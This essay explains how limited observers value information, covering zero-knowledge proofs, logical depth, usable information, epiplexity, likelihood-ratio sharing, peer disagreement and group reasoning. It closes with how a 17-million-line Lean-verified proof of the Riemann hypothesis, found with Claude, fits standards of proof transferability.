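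Some conversations can convince Bob of a mathematical fact without giving him any other knowledge. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and colleagues, journal version 1989) describes one that concerns quadratic residues. A number is a quadratic residue modulo 15 if it is the remainder when some square is divided by 15. Among the numbers that share no factor with 15, only 1 and 4 are residues. If the modulus is hundreds of digits long and Bob doesn't know its factors, he has no known feasible way to tell in every case whether a number is a residue.

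Suppose Alice can decide, and wants to convince Bob that 2 is not a residue. We can follow the steps with 15 in place of the large modulus:

- Bob secretly tosses a coin and squares a random number that shares no factor with 15.
- If the coin lands heads, he sends the remainder of the square, which is 1 or 4. If it lands tails, he doubles the square first, so the remainder is 2 or 8.
- Alice replies with how the coin fell.

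She can always do this if 2 is not a residue. If she made the same claim about 4, which is a residue, Bob would send 1 or 4 equally often in both cases, so she would have to guess. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

Bob is now convinced, but he learned from each reply only how his own coin fell. He could have written out the whole conversation in advance. He might learn more by cheating. With a large modulus, he could send 42 without knowing whether it is a residue, and Alice might give him an answer he couldn't compute himself. Goldwasser and colleagues devised a longer procedure that prevents this.

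The zero in such a case excludes the theorem itself. Their definition covers only true claims, and the simulator can rely on the claim being true, so the definition measures what Bob gets beyond the conclusion. We can extend their reasoning to the conclusion, giving it a value of at most one bit, because Bob could have guessed a yes-or-no answer with probability 1/2. That limit is the same whether Alice took an hour or a century to find the answer.

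### Valuing a message by the work it saves

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure in 1988 that counts computing time instead. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey, quotes his view that the value of a message lies in its "buried redundancy", the parts that the receiver could have figured out, but only with great effort. An almanac listing the Moon's position on every day of a century contains no more Shannon information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but people buy it because somebody else has already done the calculations.

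Bennett called his measure logical depth. Roughly, the depth of an object is the time a computer needs to produce it from a description that is nearly as short as possible. His *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) gives a more exact version, in which an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. A program that contains the almanac's whole table can print it quickly, but that program is far longer than one that contains the equations, so the almanac bears signs of a long calculation.

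Many long strings are shallow. Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that a random string has no description much shorter than itself, so a program that simply prints it is both the fastest and close to the shortest possible. A million zeros are also shallow, since a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of pi are a better candidate for depth, because they look random and the known short programs for them are slow. Nobody has proved that they are deep, because nobody has ruled out a program that is both short and fast.

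An object can also be deep relative to another, meaning that every near-minimal program for computing the first from the second is slow. Our primes seem to be deep relative to their product. A short program that searches for the product's factors is slow, as far as anyone knows, and a fast program would have to contain one of the factors, which would add about a thousand bits. The product isn't deep relative to the primes, because multiplying them is fast.

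Depth works less well for short answers. One digit of pi is never deep, because a program that simply prints it can't be made much shorter. The economist's list of thirteen variables out of a hundred takes only 53 bits to write down, and a program describing the search might be longer than that. So the list isn't significantly deep, even relative to the data, despite the years of searching behind it. Depth measures the evidence of past work that an object contains, and a short object can't contain much. This makes depth a poor measure for the answers many listeners want, which are often a single number or a yes or no.

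Depth suits a theory of sharing in one respect, because repeating a string hardly changes its depth, so a second copy of the almanac saves no further work. But we can't find the combined depth of two messages by adding their separate depths. Bennett takes a deep string x and a random string r of the same length, and forms a third string y, which has a 1 wherever x and r differ. If x begins 1011 and r begins 0110, y begins 1101. Both r and y are almost certainly shallow, since each looks like the result of coin tosses. Yet two people who each hold one of these shallow strings can combine them to recover x, the result of a very long computation, immediately.

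### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a wartime example in which encrypted messages can have high mutual information with an enemy's plans but not help whoever intercepts them. They therefore measure how much a message improves the predictions of an observer who can use only certain methods.

We first choose a class V of predictors. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question Y, with or without the message X, and pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the class can achieve without the message, and H_V(Y given X) is the lowest with it. The usable information is the difference:

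I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X).

Suppose a company has three branches, and each is equally likely to have made or lost a million dollars, independently of the others. A shareholder wants to know whether the company made a profit. He has the books but only has time to read one branch's result. If that branch made money, the probability that the company did is 3/4, because the company lost money only if both of the other branches did.

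| What the shareholder has | Lowest average penalty (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 |
| the books, with time to read one result | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| the accountant's announcement of a profit or a loss | 0 | 1 |

The accountant computed the announcement from the books, yet it gives this shareholder five times as much usable information as the books do. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for usable information. For someone who can use every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and both the books and the announcement carry 1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) likewise describes decryption as a computation that increases the usable information in a text.

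The score can also be negative in a single case. If the shareholder reads about a profitable branch but the company lost money, he gives the truth a probability of 1/4, when he would have given it 1/2 without the books. His penalty is 2 bits instead of 1, so the books were worth −1 bit to him. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information also depends on direction. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but a reader given two primes learns everything about their product, while a reader given the product learns little about the primes.

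This measure is the most natural for a listener with a question to answer, but it has two weaknesses when applied to the results of reasoning.

Finzi and colleagues point out that the class limits how long it takes to use a predictor but not how long it takes to find one. The economist's colleague, for example, can run any regression on thirteen variables in a moment, so his class might contain all of them. The best regression is then already in the class, and the definition assumes that he uses it. The economist's list is therefore worth zero to him, as it was to a logically omniscient listener.

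The other weakness is that mathematical facts don't vary. Suppose the question is whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. One very simple predictor always gives the right answer with certainty, because all it does is repeat that answer. If the class contains it, the penalty is zero before anyone sends a message. To get a sensible result, we have to ask about a large collection of digits and require the predictor to work from the position of each one. If the positions are remote enough, a fast predictor can presumably do no better than guess, which brings back the earlier figure of about 3.3 bits for an announcement. But this is an average over the collection, and somebody has to choose the collection. (Goldwasser and colleagues' definition similarly covers inputs of growing length, because for any single number there is a fast program with the factors written into it.)

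### Structure and randomness

Finzi and colleagues wanted to know what an observer can learn from data when no particular question has been set. They imagine sending data in two parts. The sender first transmits a program that predicts the data, then whatever extra bits the receiver needs to reconstruct the data from those predictions. Among the programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that makes the expected total length as small as possible:

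|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of extra bits. For the best program, the length is called the epiplexity of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and the second term is called the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much time would find worth describing, and the entropy measures what still looks random. A program may contain memorized answers, but these add to its length.

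A million coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since "every sequence is equally likely" can be written as a very short program. An alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either.

On these definitions, a deterministic computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy is close to the full length of the output. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so the output contains a lot of apparent randomness but little structure to learn.

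Other computations produce structure. One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each black or white. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new color based on its current color and its two neighbors' colors. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows, then trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What the patterns look like | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
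|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | repeating | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | high | low |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | medium | high |

The programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 are almost identical and take the same number of steps. The models learned rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computing power. So the amount of computation used to produce a message doesn't determine how much a limited observer can learn from it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to price results by the effort they took.

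Predicting data may also require more information than the program that generated it contains. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the murderer first but the reader has to infer who it was. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, the model's average penalty settled at h bits, but the computing power needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the model was trying all 2ʰ ways to fill in the gaps. Hiding a few cells raised the epiplexity, although it made the data no harder to generate.

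### When the order of the data matters

In Shannon's theory, X followed by Y contains the same information as Y followed by X. This can't be right for observers with limited computing power. If they read two primes and then their product, the product is unsurprising, but if they read the product first, the primes are almost as surprising as they would have been without it.

Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this for one-way permutations, which scramble n-bit strings in a way that is easy to carry out and hard to undo. If such permutations exist, the total time-bounded entropy is greater when the scrambled string comes first than when the original does, and the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows.

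Such an observer can't be coherent either. Suppose the string has 300 bits. In the easy order, the observer assigns the original string probability 2⁻³⁰⁰ and then its scrambled form probability 1, so the pair has probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. In the hard order, the observer assigns the scrambled string probability 2⁻³⁰⁰ but then has to guess the original, so the pair has a far lower probability. Bayes' theorem requires the two results to be equal. Finzi and colleagues prove that any feasible predictor that does well in the easy direction must violate this equality for at least one string, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

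This matters for sharing results because two people who hear the same two messages in different orders end up with the same messages, but adding up what each message was worth on arrival gives a different total for each person.

The experiments showed the same effect. A model predicting the result of eight steps of rule 30 reached the theoretical minimum penalty, while a model recovering the starting row stayed well above it. The researchers also trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, giving some the moves before the final position and others the position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised its epiplexity, except when computing power was very limited. After further training on new tasks, the models that saw the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

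This supports the idea that epiplexity measures something a learner can reuse, though it is only one comparison. Finzi and colleagues also compared collections of web text, chess games and small images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the structure a model finds may be irrelevant to it. The figures are rough, since one of their two estimation methods typically gives results several times higher than the other, though the two mostly rank the data in the same order.

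### Receivers who can deduce

A different line of work gives the receiver more ability instead of less. In *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory*, Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask how few bits Alice can send Bob to let him prove something he can't yet prove, if he will draw conclusions from them.

Suppose there are two simple sentences, p and q, which give four combinations of truth values. What Bob can deduce from Alice's sentence depends only on the set of combinations in which it is true. There are 16 such sets, so if all are equally likely, Alice needs 4 bits to tell Bob which one it is, however long her sentence is. If she knows that Bob already has p, only two combinations remain possible for him. These have four subsets, so 2 bits are enough. If she knows that he can already deduce her sentence, she doesn't need to send anything.

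Lastras and colleagues find upper and lower limits on how much communication is needed in many variants of this problem, including some where Alice doesn't know what Bob knows and they have to exchange several messages. The limits all involve the same function, which resembles entropy. To motivate the problem, Lastras and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked which sentence we should pass on if a disaster destroyed all scientific knowledge. He chose the statement that all things are made of atoms. It takes only a few dozen bits to send, and later scientists could recover a great deal from it.

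But they would need centuries of experiments and calculation. This theory minimizes the amount of data sent and ignores the work of deducing, so the shortest message may leave Bob with the most work. Bennett would say such a message has little value. If Bob has a slow computer and a fast connection, he would much rather have the almanac than the equations.

### How much did the sender send?

All of the measures for limited observers depend on who receives the message, so it is hard for two people to agree on how much information passed between them. The woman who chose the two primes gains nothing from seeing them written next to their product, nor does someone who has already found the factors, but a stranger gains about a thousand bits.

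Shannon's measure also depends on what the receiver already knows. But if the sender and receiver share a prior and know which messages the receiver has seen, they can calculate the same amount of information. When the receiver has limited computing power, the two must also agree on what he can work out. He may not know this, because he may have overlooked a shortcut. In the primes example, nobody knows for certain, because no one has proved that factoring is hard.

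One response is to set a limit that holds for every receiver in a broad class, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. Alice can then be sure she has revealed at most two bits to anyone who computes in polynomial time, without knowing anything else about them. This guarantee suits a cryptographer but is much less helpful to someone trying to inform people. Addition takes polynomial time, so by this standard the accountant's announcement conveys no knowledge, even though it conveyed a full bit to the shareholder with time to read only one line.

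Finzi and colleagues found that an observer with more computing power can have less to learn from the same data, which counts against taking the most capable observer as the standard. With moderate computing power, the best models for rule 54 learned a growing set of recurring patterns and how they collide. Above a certain level, simulating the rule step by step worked better. The simulation takes a much shorter program and doesn't need the patterns, so the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

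The usable information in a message can also change after it arrives. Readers may learn nothing from an encrypted letter in an archive for fifty years, until someone finds a faster way to break the code. The letter's usable information then rises, even though nobody has sent anything new about its contents.

These disagreements make it risky to add up the value of several results. Suppose two colleagues separately send Bob the factors of 8,051, one sending 83 and the other 97. Either number alone would save him a few minutes of work, since he can get the other with a single division, so each colleague can reasonably claim to have saved him that time. Adding these savings together would count the same work twice, even though the messages contain different numbers and neither colleague copied the other. To notice this, the colleagues would have to know that Bob can divide.

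## Sending a conclusion or sending the argument, 1986 to 2026

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a company's accounts, and after a week's work Alice concludes that the company is insolvent. She could send Bob only her conclusion, a likelihood ratio such as 7 to 3 in favor of insolvency, or the whole argument, so that he can check every step. Bob can read a conclusion in a second and may need days for an argument, but reading the argument can save him from mistakes when he hears from several people at once.

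### Judging a debate by what people learn

The 2009 essay *Be logically informative* applied the measure that gives 3.3 bits to a digit of pi to debates. Debaters are partly trying to find out what follows from what, so the essay recommends judging their remarks by how much logical information they supply. A speaker supplies little by repeating a point, refuting a view that nobody holds or citing sources for something nobody doubts. Repairing an opponent's bad argument can be more useful than rejecting it, since one weak step can ruin an otherwise sound argument. In a larger group, the average member should spend more time looking for obscure arguments, presumably because somebody else will already have thought of the obvious ones.

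The essay also warns against drifting from one related question to another. To find out whether subsidized raspberries would make people happier, you might ask whether they would make you happier, and then whether you like raspberries more than most people do. Each question bears on the one before, but you learn almost nothing about people in general from the last one. Similarly, if you flip two fair coins, the total number of heads carries half a bit of information about the first coin, and the second coin carries half a bit about the total, but the second coin carries no information about the first.

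These are sensible rules, but the essay doesn't define the quantity behind them. A remark may be news to one member of a group and old to another, so we would need to know whose credences count. We would also need to know how listeners spread their credence over impossible worlds, and how to add up the information from two arguments that overlap. Also, −log₂ p measures only the information in the conclusion. If Bob trusts Alice and so already has credence 0.99 that the company is insolvent, an argument that makes him certain adds only about 0.015 bits, however much he learns from its steps.

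### Three people with the same accounts

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each study a company's accounts, and each tells Dan that it is insolvent. Dan started with even odds, and he knows that each of them gets questions like this right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct.

If Alice, Bob and Carol make independent errors, the probability of three yeses is 0.7³ = 0.343 if the company is insolvent and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it isn't, so the odds of insolvency rise to about 12.7:1. If Bob and Carol copied Alice, only her answer counts, and the odds are 7:3. If Dan doesn't know which happened and thinks there is a 50% chance of copying, he has to average the probabilities of three yeses in the two cases.

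| What Dan knows about the three answers | Odds of insolvency | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| their errors are independent | 12.7:1 | 0.93 |
| there is a 50% chance that two copied the third | 3.2:1 | 0.76 |
| two copied the third | 7:3 | 0.70 |

The middle figure is much closer to the bottom one because three independent people rarely all make the same mistake. If all three are wrong in the middle case, there is a 92% chance that they copied.

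Agreement among more people can be weaker evidence that their answer is right. If each person is right 70% of the time and there is a 10% chance that everybody copied one person, three matching answers give odds of about 7:1 that the answer is right, but ten give only 3.2:1. Ten independent people would all be right only about 3% of the time, so unanimity among ten people is a sign of copying.

But if Alice has a proof, Dan can check it. Once he is certain that it is sound, he is also certain of the conclusion, and the three reports add nothing.

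### Sending a likelihood ratio

Dan could combine the answers because he knew how reliable each person was. Often a listener hears only a credence, such as "I'm 65% sure". Averaging it with their own can work badly, as Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) show in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. In their example, Jane and James both start with credence 0.2 that a coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time, and otherwise think it fair. Each tosses it five times. Jane gets five heads, which raises her credence to 0.65, and James gets four heads and a tail, which raises his to 0.39. Their average is 0.52, but someone who saw all ten tosses would have credence 0.83.

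Averaging fails because both numbers include the same initial doubt about the coin. Jane and James would do better to exchange likelihood ratios, which exclude that doubt. Hers is about 7.5 and his is about 2.5. Multiplying them gives about 19, which turns the initial odds of 1:4 into roughly 5:1.

Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the ratios must be independent. If James had watched Jane's tosses instead of making his own, he would also have a ratio of 7.5, and multiplying the two would give 56 when the right answer was still 7.5. People who reason from shared data have the same problem. Alice and Bob share one set of accounts, so they can't multiply ratios based on what the accounts show. They can multiply ratios that reflect how reliably each of them reads accounts, such as the 7:3 above, but only if they make their mistakes independently.

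A likelihood ratio can be useful even to someone who can't say what they learned. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away with credence 0.7 that it is green, 0.25 that it is blue and 0.05 that it is violet. The glimpse doesn't make them certain of any statement. Under Jeffrey's rule, they take these new credences as given and adjust their other credences to fit. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed virtual evidence, which expresses an update as a likelihood ratio without stating what was learned. Experiments in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) confirm that misinterpreting uncertain evidence can lead to vastly different results.

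*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) compares the two rules using a disease that 1% of people have. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A nurse glimpses a patient's result and sends the doctor the figure "80% positive".

- If the nurse means that the doctor's credence in a positive result should now be 0.8, Jeffrey's rule applies. The disease has probability 15.4% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one, so the doctor's credence in the disease should be 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%.
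- If the nurse means that the glimpse favored a positive result by 4 to 1, Pearl's rule applies. The doctor has to combine this ratio with the fact that positive results are rare to begin with, and should have a credence of about 3%.

So the doctor has to know whether the nurse's figure already takes account of how rare positive results are.

The rules also differ when a second message arrives. Suppose a listener starts with credence 0.5 that the cloth is green, and two witnesses send the figures 0.7 and 0.6. Under Jeffrey's rule, the listener ends up with whichever figure came last. That is reasonable if the second witness had taken the first one's glimpse into account. Under Pearl's rule, the ratios 7:3 and 3:2 multiply to 7:2, a credence of about 0.78, in either order. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) traces this difference to whether we assume the pieces of evidence are independent.

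In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski applied these ideas to reasoning. He pointed out that we can describe any change in credences as virtual evidence if we divide the possibilities finely enough and no credence rises from zero. If Alice thinks about a conjecture for an hour and her odds on it move from 1:1 to 3:1, the change is equivalent to virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. She can send Bob this number even if she can't say which of her thoughts changed her odds.

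But Alice calculated the 3 from the change in her odds, so it can't also justify that change. Bob could instead treat her message as an ordinary event and ask how often she would send it if the conjecture were true and how often if it were false. If she tends to overreact, he might count her 3 as a 1.5. This is sound when Bob knows her record. Demski doubts that it works in general for one's own reasoning, because a reasoner often has no earlier credence about what its next thought will be.

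People who pass ratios around also have to remove their own contributions from what comes back. Suppose Alice sends Bob a ratio of 3. He multiplies it by an independent 2 of his own and sends Carol 6, and she multiplies that by another independent 2 and sends Alice 12. That total is correct and already includes Alice's 3, but if she doesn't realize this, she will multiply by 3 again and get 36. Pearl designed a message-passing method that prevents this by leaving out of each message whatever came from its recipient. It gives exact results in networks without loops, but in a loop like this one, evidence can return to its source by another route. People can often tell where an argument came from by reading it, so if Alice and Carol had both relied on the same lemma, Bob could see this from their arguments but not from their ratios.

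### Screening off the speaker

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains why an argument can also make its author's reputation irrelevant. In his example, Arthur believes a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist but doubts an equally surprising one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If both then give full technical arguments that Arthur can follow and finds equally good, the geologist has at most a minor advantage.

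A sprinkler provides a comparison. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night makes no further difference. We say that the sprinkler screens off the night. Similarly, if experts believe things because of the arguments for them, then

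P(truth given argument and expert) = P(truth given argument).

Yudkowsky accepts that this is never completely true in practice. A leading expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step may take intuition that comes only with decades of experience. Even sound arguments can mislead if the speaker chooses which ones to present. Robin Hanson commented that people rarely publish their full case, and that the arguments they give are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

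The equation also assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose Bob starts with even odds that a proof is sound, and he approves 95% of sound proofs but also 20% of flawed ones. If he approves this proof, his odds rise to 4.75:1. An expert who approves 99% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones then approves it too. If their errors are independent, her approval multiplies the odds by almost 20, to about 94:1. Her verdict is stronger evidence for Bob than his own reading was, even though he has the entire argument. It would add nothing only if his own checking were perfect.

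Bob may also overestimate how well he can check an argument. A reader of the essay remarked in 2024 that popular cranks do well in debates partly because audiences think they understand the technical arguments when they don't. A single flaw can make an argument fail, and someone who follows most of the steps may miss it.

A good argument can also change Bob's mind about more than its conclusion. Suppose the company might be insolvent because of bad loans or because of falling sales. If Bob conditions only on its insolvency, his odds between insolvency from bad loans and insolvency from falling sales don't change. But if Alice's argument starts from the loans, it should change those odds. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) proposes a rule called active conditioning for cases like this, where someone learns that a statement is true and also changes their view of what makes it true.

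### Is a peer's verdict evidence?

Philosophers have debated what to do when someone equally capable, with the same evidence and arguments, reaches a different conclusion. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly argued that a person who has judged the evidence correctly need not move towards a peer who hasn't. When you draw a conclusion from evidence, you don't treat your own belief as further evidence for it, since that would be double counting. Kelly saw no reason to treat a peer's belief differently.

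David Christensen replied in 2007 with the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill. Each works out the shares in their head, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have similar records at arithmetic, and it seems obvious that both should become much less confident. A calculation supports this. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, they make mistakes independently, and they never make the same one. There is a 0.09 chance that only the first is right, the same chance that only the second is, and a 0.01 chance that both are wrong. Since they disagree, each should have a credence of 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, in their own answer.

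Adam Elga added an objection in the same year. If you favored your own answer whenever you disagreed with a peer, you could conclude after enough disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever checking who had been right.

By 2010 Kelly held that a peer's opinion counts, but only alongside the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.8. Kelly found it implausible that meeting each other had made a credence of 0.8 reasonable.

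He was right about that, but his double-counting argument fails for people who make mistakes. Your own belief can't serve as a check on your reasoning because it contains the same errors. A peer's belief is likely to contain different ones, so although it adds no evidence about the world, it is evidence about whether you read the existing evidence correctly. Someone who knew they had reasoned perfectly could ignore it, but few people know that. By Hanson's theorem, people who openly go on disagreeing must also disagree about each other's average errors.

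### How groups use a correct answer

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out conditions under which one member of a group can demonstrate a correct answer to the rest. The members must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer, and the person who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. When these conditions hold, one correct member is usually enough to bring the group to the right answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

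In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave small groups a task with four cards, which showed E, K, 4 and 7. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Typically 10% to 20% of people solve this alone, but 70% to 80% of Moshman and Geil's participants solved it in their groups.

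Groups might simply follow their most confident member, who may also tend to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this with a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes. (In D'Agostino and Floridi's terms, the argument has depth 1.)

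In one experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer and then read a short argument for the right one, which they were told came from another participant. Sixty-five switched, and 62 of them could then explain the answer correctly. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle switched when they read an argument for the wrong answer. People who were more confident of their wrong answer were no less likely to switch. To check that the wording alone didn't persuade people, the researchers also attached the same argument to a puzzle that asked whether a married person was looking at another married person. The argument is invalid there, and only 1 of 26 people was persuaded by it.

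Students then discussed the original puzzle in groups, and the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved the puzzle beforehand. All 11 adopted that member's answer, even though someone else was more confident in some of them.

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used the same puzzle to compare arguments with bare conclusions more directly. Participants who had answered wrongly received one of several messages.

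| Message | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants chose the right answer | 0% |
| the same, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| 5 of 50 chose the right answer, with an argument for each | 47% |
| the experimenters say which answer is right | 39% |
| the same, with an argument | 78% |

The zero in the first row is surprising, since 45 matching answers would be overwhelming evidence if each person were right 70% of the time and made independent errors. But about nine people in ten get this trick question wrong. If each person chose between two answers and was right only 10% of the time, every vote for an answer would be evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Participants who ignored the majority may therefore have done the right thing in general, though they probably did so because they were sure of themselves.

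When each person who was persuaded wrote out the argument for the next, the eighth generation's version was still about as convincing as the first. People seemed to rebuild the argument instead of memorizing it. When others received an incomplete argument, only 22% of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 50% for a complete one. But 18 of the 26 who switched after an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one themselves. Conclusions that people accepted on authority didn't spread well. When the message was that the experimenters had told another participant the answer, 4 of 28 people switched, and only one of them passed that reason on.

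Claidière and colleagues also simulated a population in which 10% find the right argument alone and the rest have a 50% chance of being persuaded when they hear it. If each person hears one argument from the previous generation, about 18% end up with the right one. If each hears three, about half do. Repetition helps here because it gives more people a chance to hear the right argument, but those who already understand it gain nothing from hearing it again.

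A group doesn't always adopt the right answer when one of its members has it. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek found in 1997 that when the more confident member of a pair was wrong about an easy mathematical problem, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found in 2013 that people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't confident. When Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to ten-year-olds, the right answer prevailed in 14 of 15 groups on two of them but only 8 of 13 on the third. The experiments in which arguments worked best used puzzles that take two or three sentences to explain, so the results may not apply to arguments that take a week to read.

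Groups can also do more than spread one member's solution. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers by proposing equations and seeing the results. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did worse than the larger groups, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when people want the same outcome but disagree.

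### Separating information from noise

People who forecast elections or wars can't demonstrate in advance that an answer is right, so groups have to combine their judgments in some other way. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a four-year forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. It divided the quality of forecasts into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that doesn't.

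The tournament's organizers had improved accuracy by training people in probability, putting them in teams and selecting the best forecasters. Satopää and colleagues found that all three methods consistently worked in part by reducing noise, even teamwork, which one might expect to help mainly through shared information. This suggests that much of what people gain from one another comes from having their errors corrected.

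The model allows for noise that forecasters share, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose each forecast's noise has a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from a source common to everyone. Averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 1 + 3/10 = 1.3, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 1.003.

On this definition, a forecaster who draws a better conclusion from an old news report has more information, just like one who reads a new report. This fits the idea that reasoning supplies information, but it also means we can't use the model to work out how much of a forecaster's information came from reasoning.

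### Proofs that don't depend on trust

Mathematicians have stricter standards than forecasters. They usually reject a proof that leaves even a tiny known chance of error, but they accept proofs that skip steps, run to hundreds of pages or rely on a computer, even though these may well contain mistakes. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they had no good reason to treat these cases differently. Kenny Easwaran defended the mathematicians in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). He calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion by considering the steps, without relying on the author's word.

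A common test for prime numbers shows the difference. The tester picks a random number, called a base, and does a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, while an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases. A composite therefore has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing with 20 random bases, so if a number passes all 20, the tester has excellent reason to think it is prime.

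But a reader who sees the 20 calculations has to trust that the tester chose the bases at random and didn't leave out any failures. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes the test with base 2. An author could publish that calculation, and readers could repeat it without finding a mistake. They could run the test with random bases of their own, but then they would be relying on their own experiment instead of the author's. The conversation in which Alice convinces Bob that a number is not a quadratic residue has the same limitation. Bob trusts it because he tossed the coins himself, but he could have made up the transcript, so it shouldn't convince anyone else.

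Transferability explains why a mathematician can use a stranger's theorem without estimating how reliable the stranger is. It is less clear how it applies to a proof that nobody can read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish it. Yet the communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release,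 following several independent checks.

This proof meets the purpose of Easwaran's standard better than its wording. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, so the certification can't have rested on an expert considering each step. But it didn't require anyone to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for the result. An expert can read the short formal statement of the theorem and run the checking program, but still has to trust that program and the computer it runs on. A thousand people who run the same program on the same file are much like Bob and Carol copying Alice, so a second program, written separately, would add more than the other 999 runs.

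Readers of a 17-million-line proof also can't rebuild the argument in their own words, as the people in the transmission chain did, or easily see which ideas might help with another problem. A shorter proof makes both more feasible. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes computer checks that confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25. At the same pace, a person could read the shorter version in less than a month.

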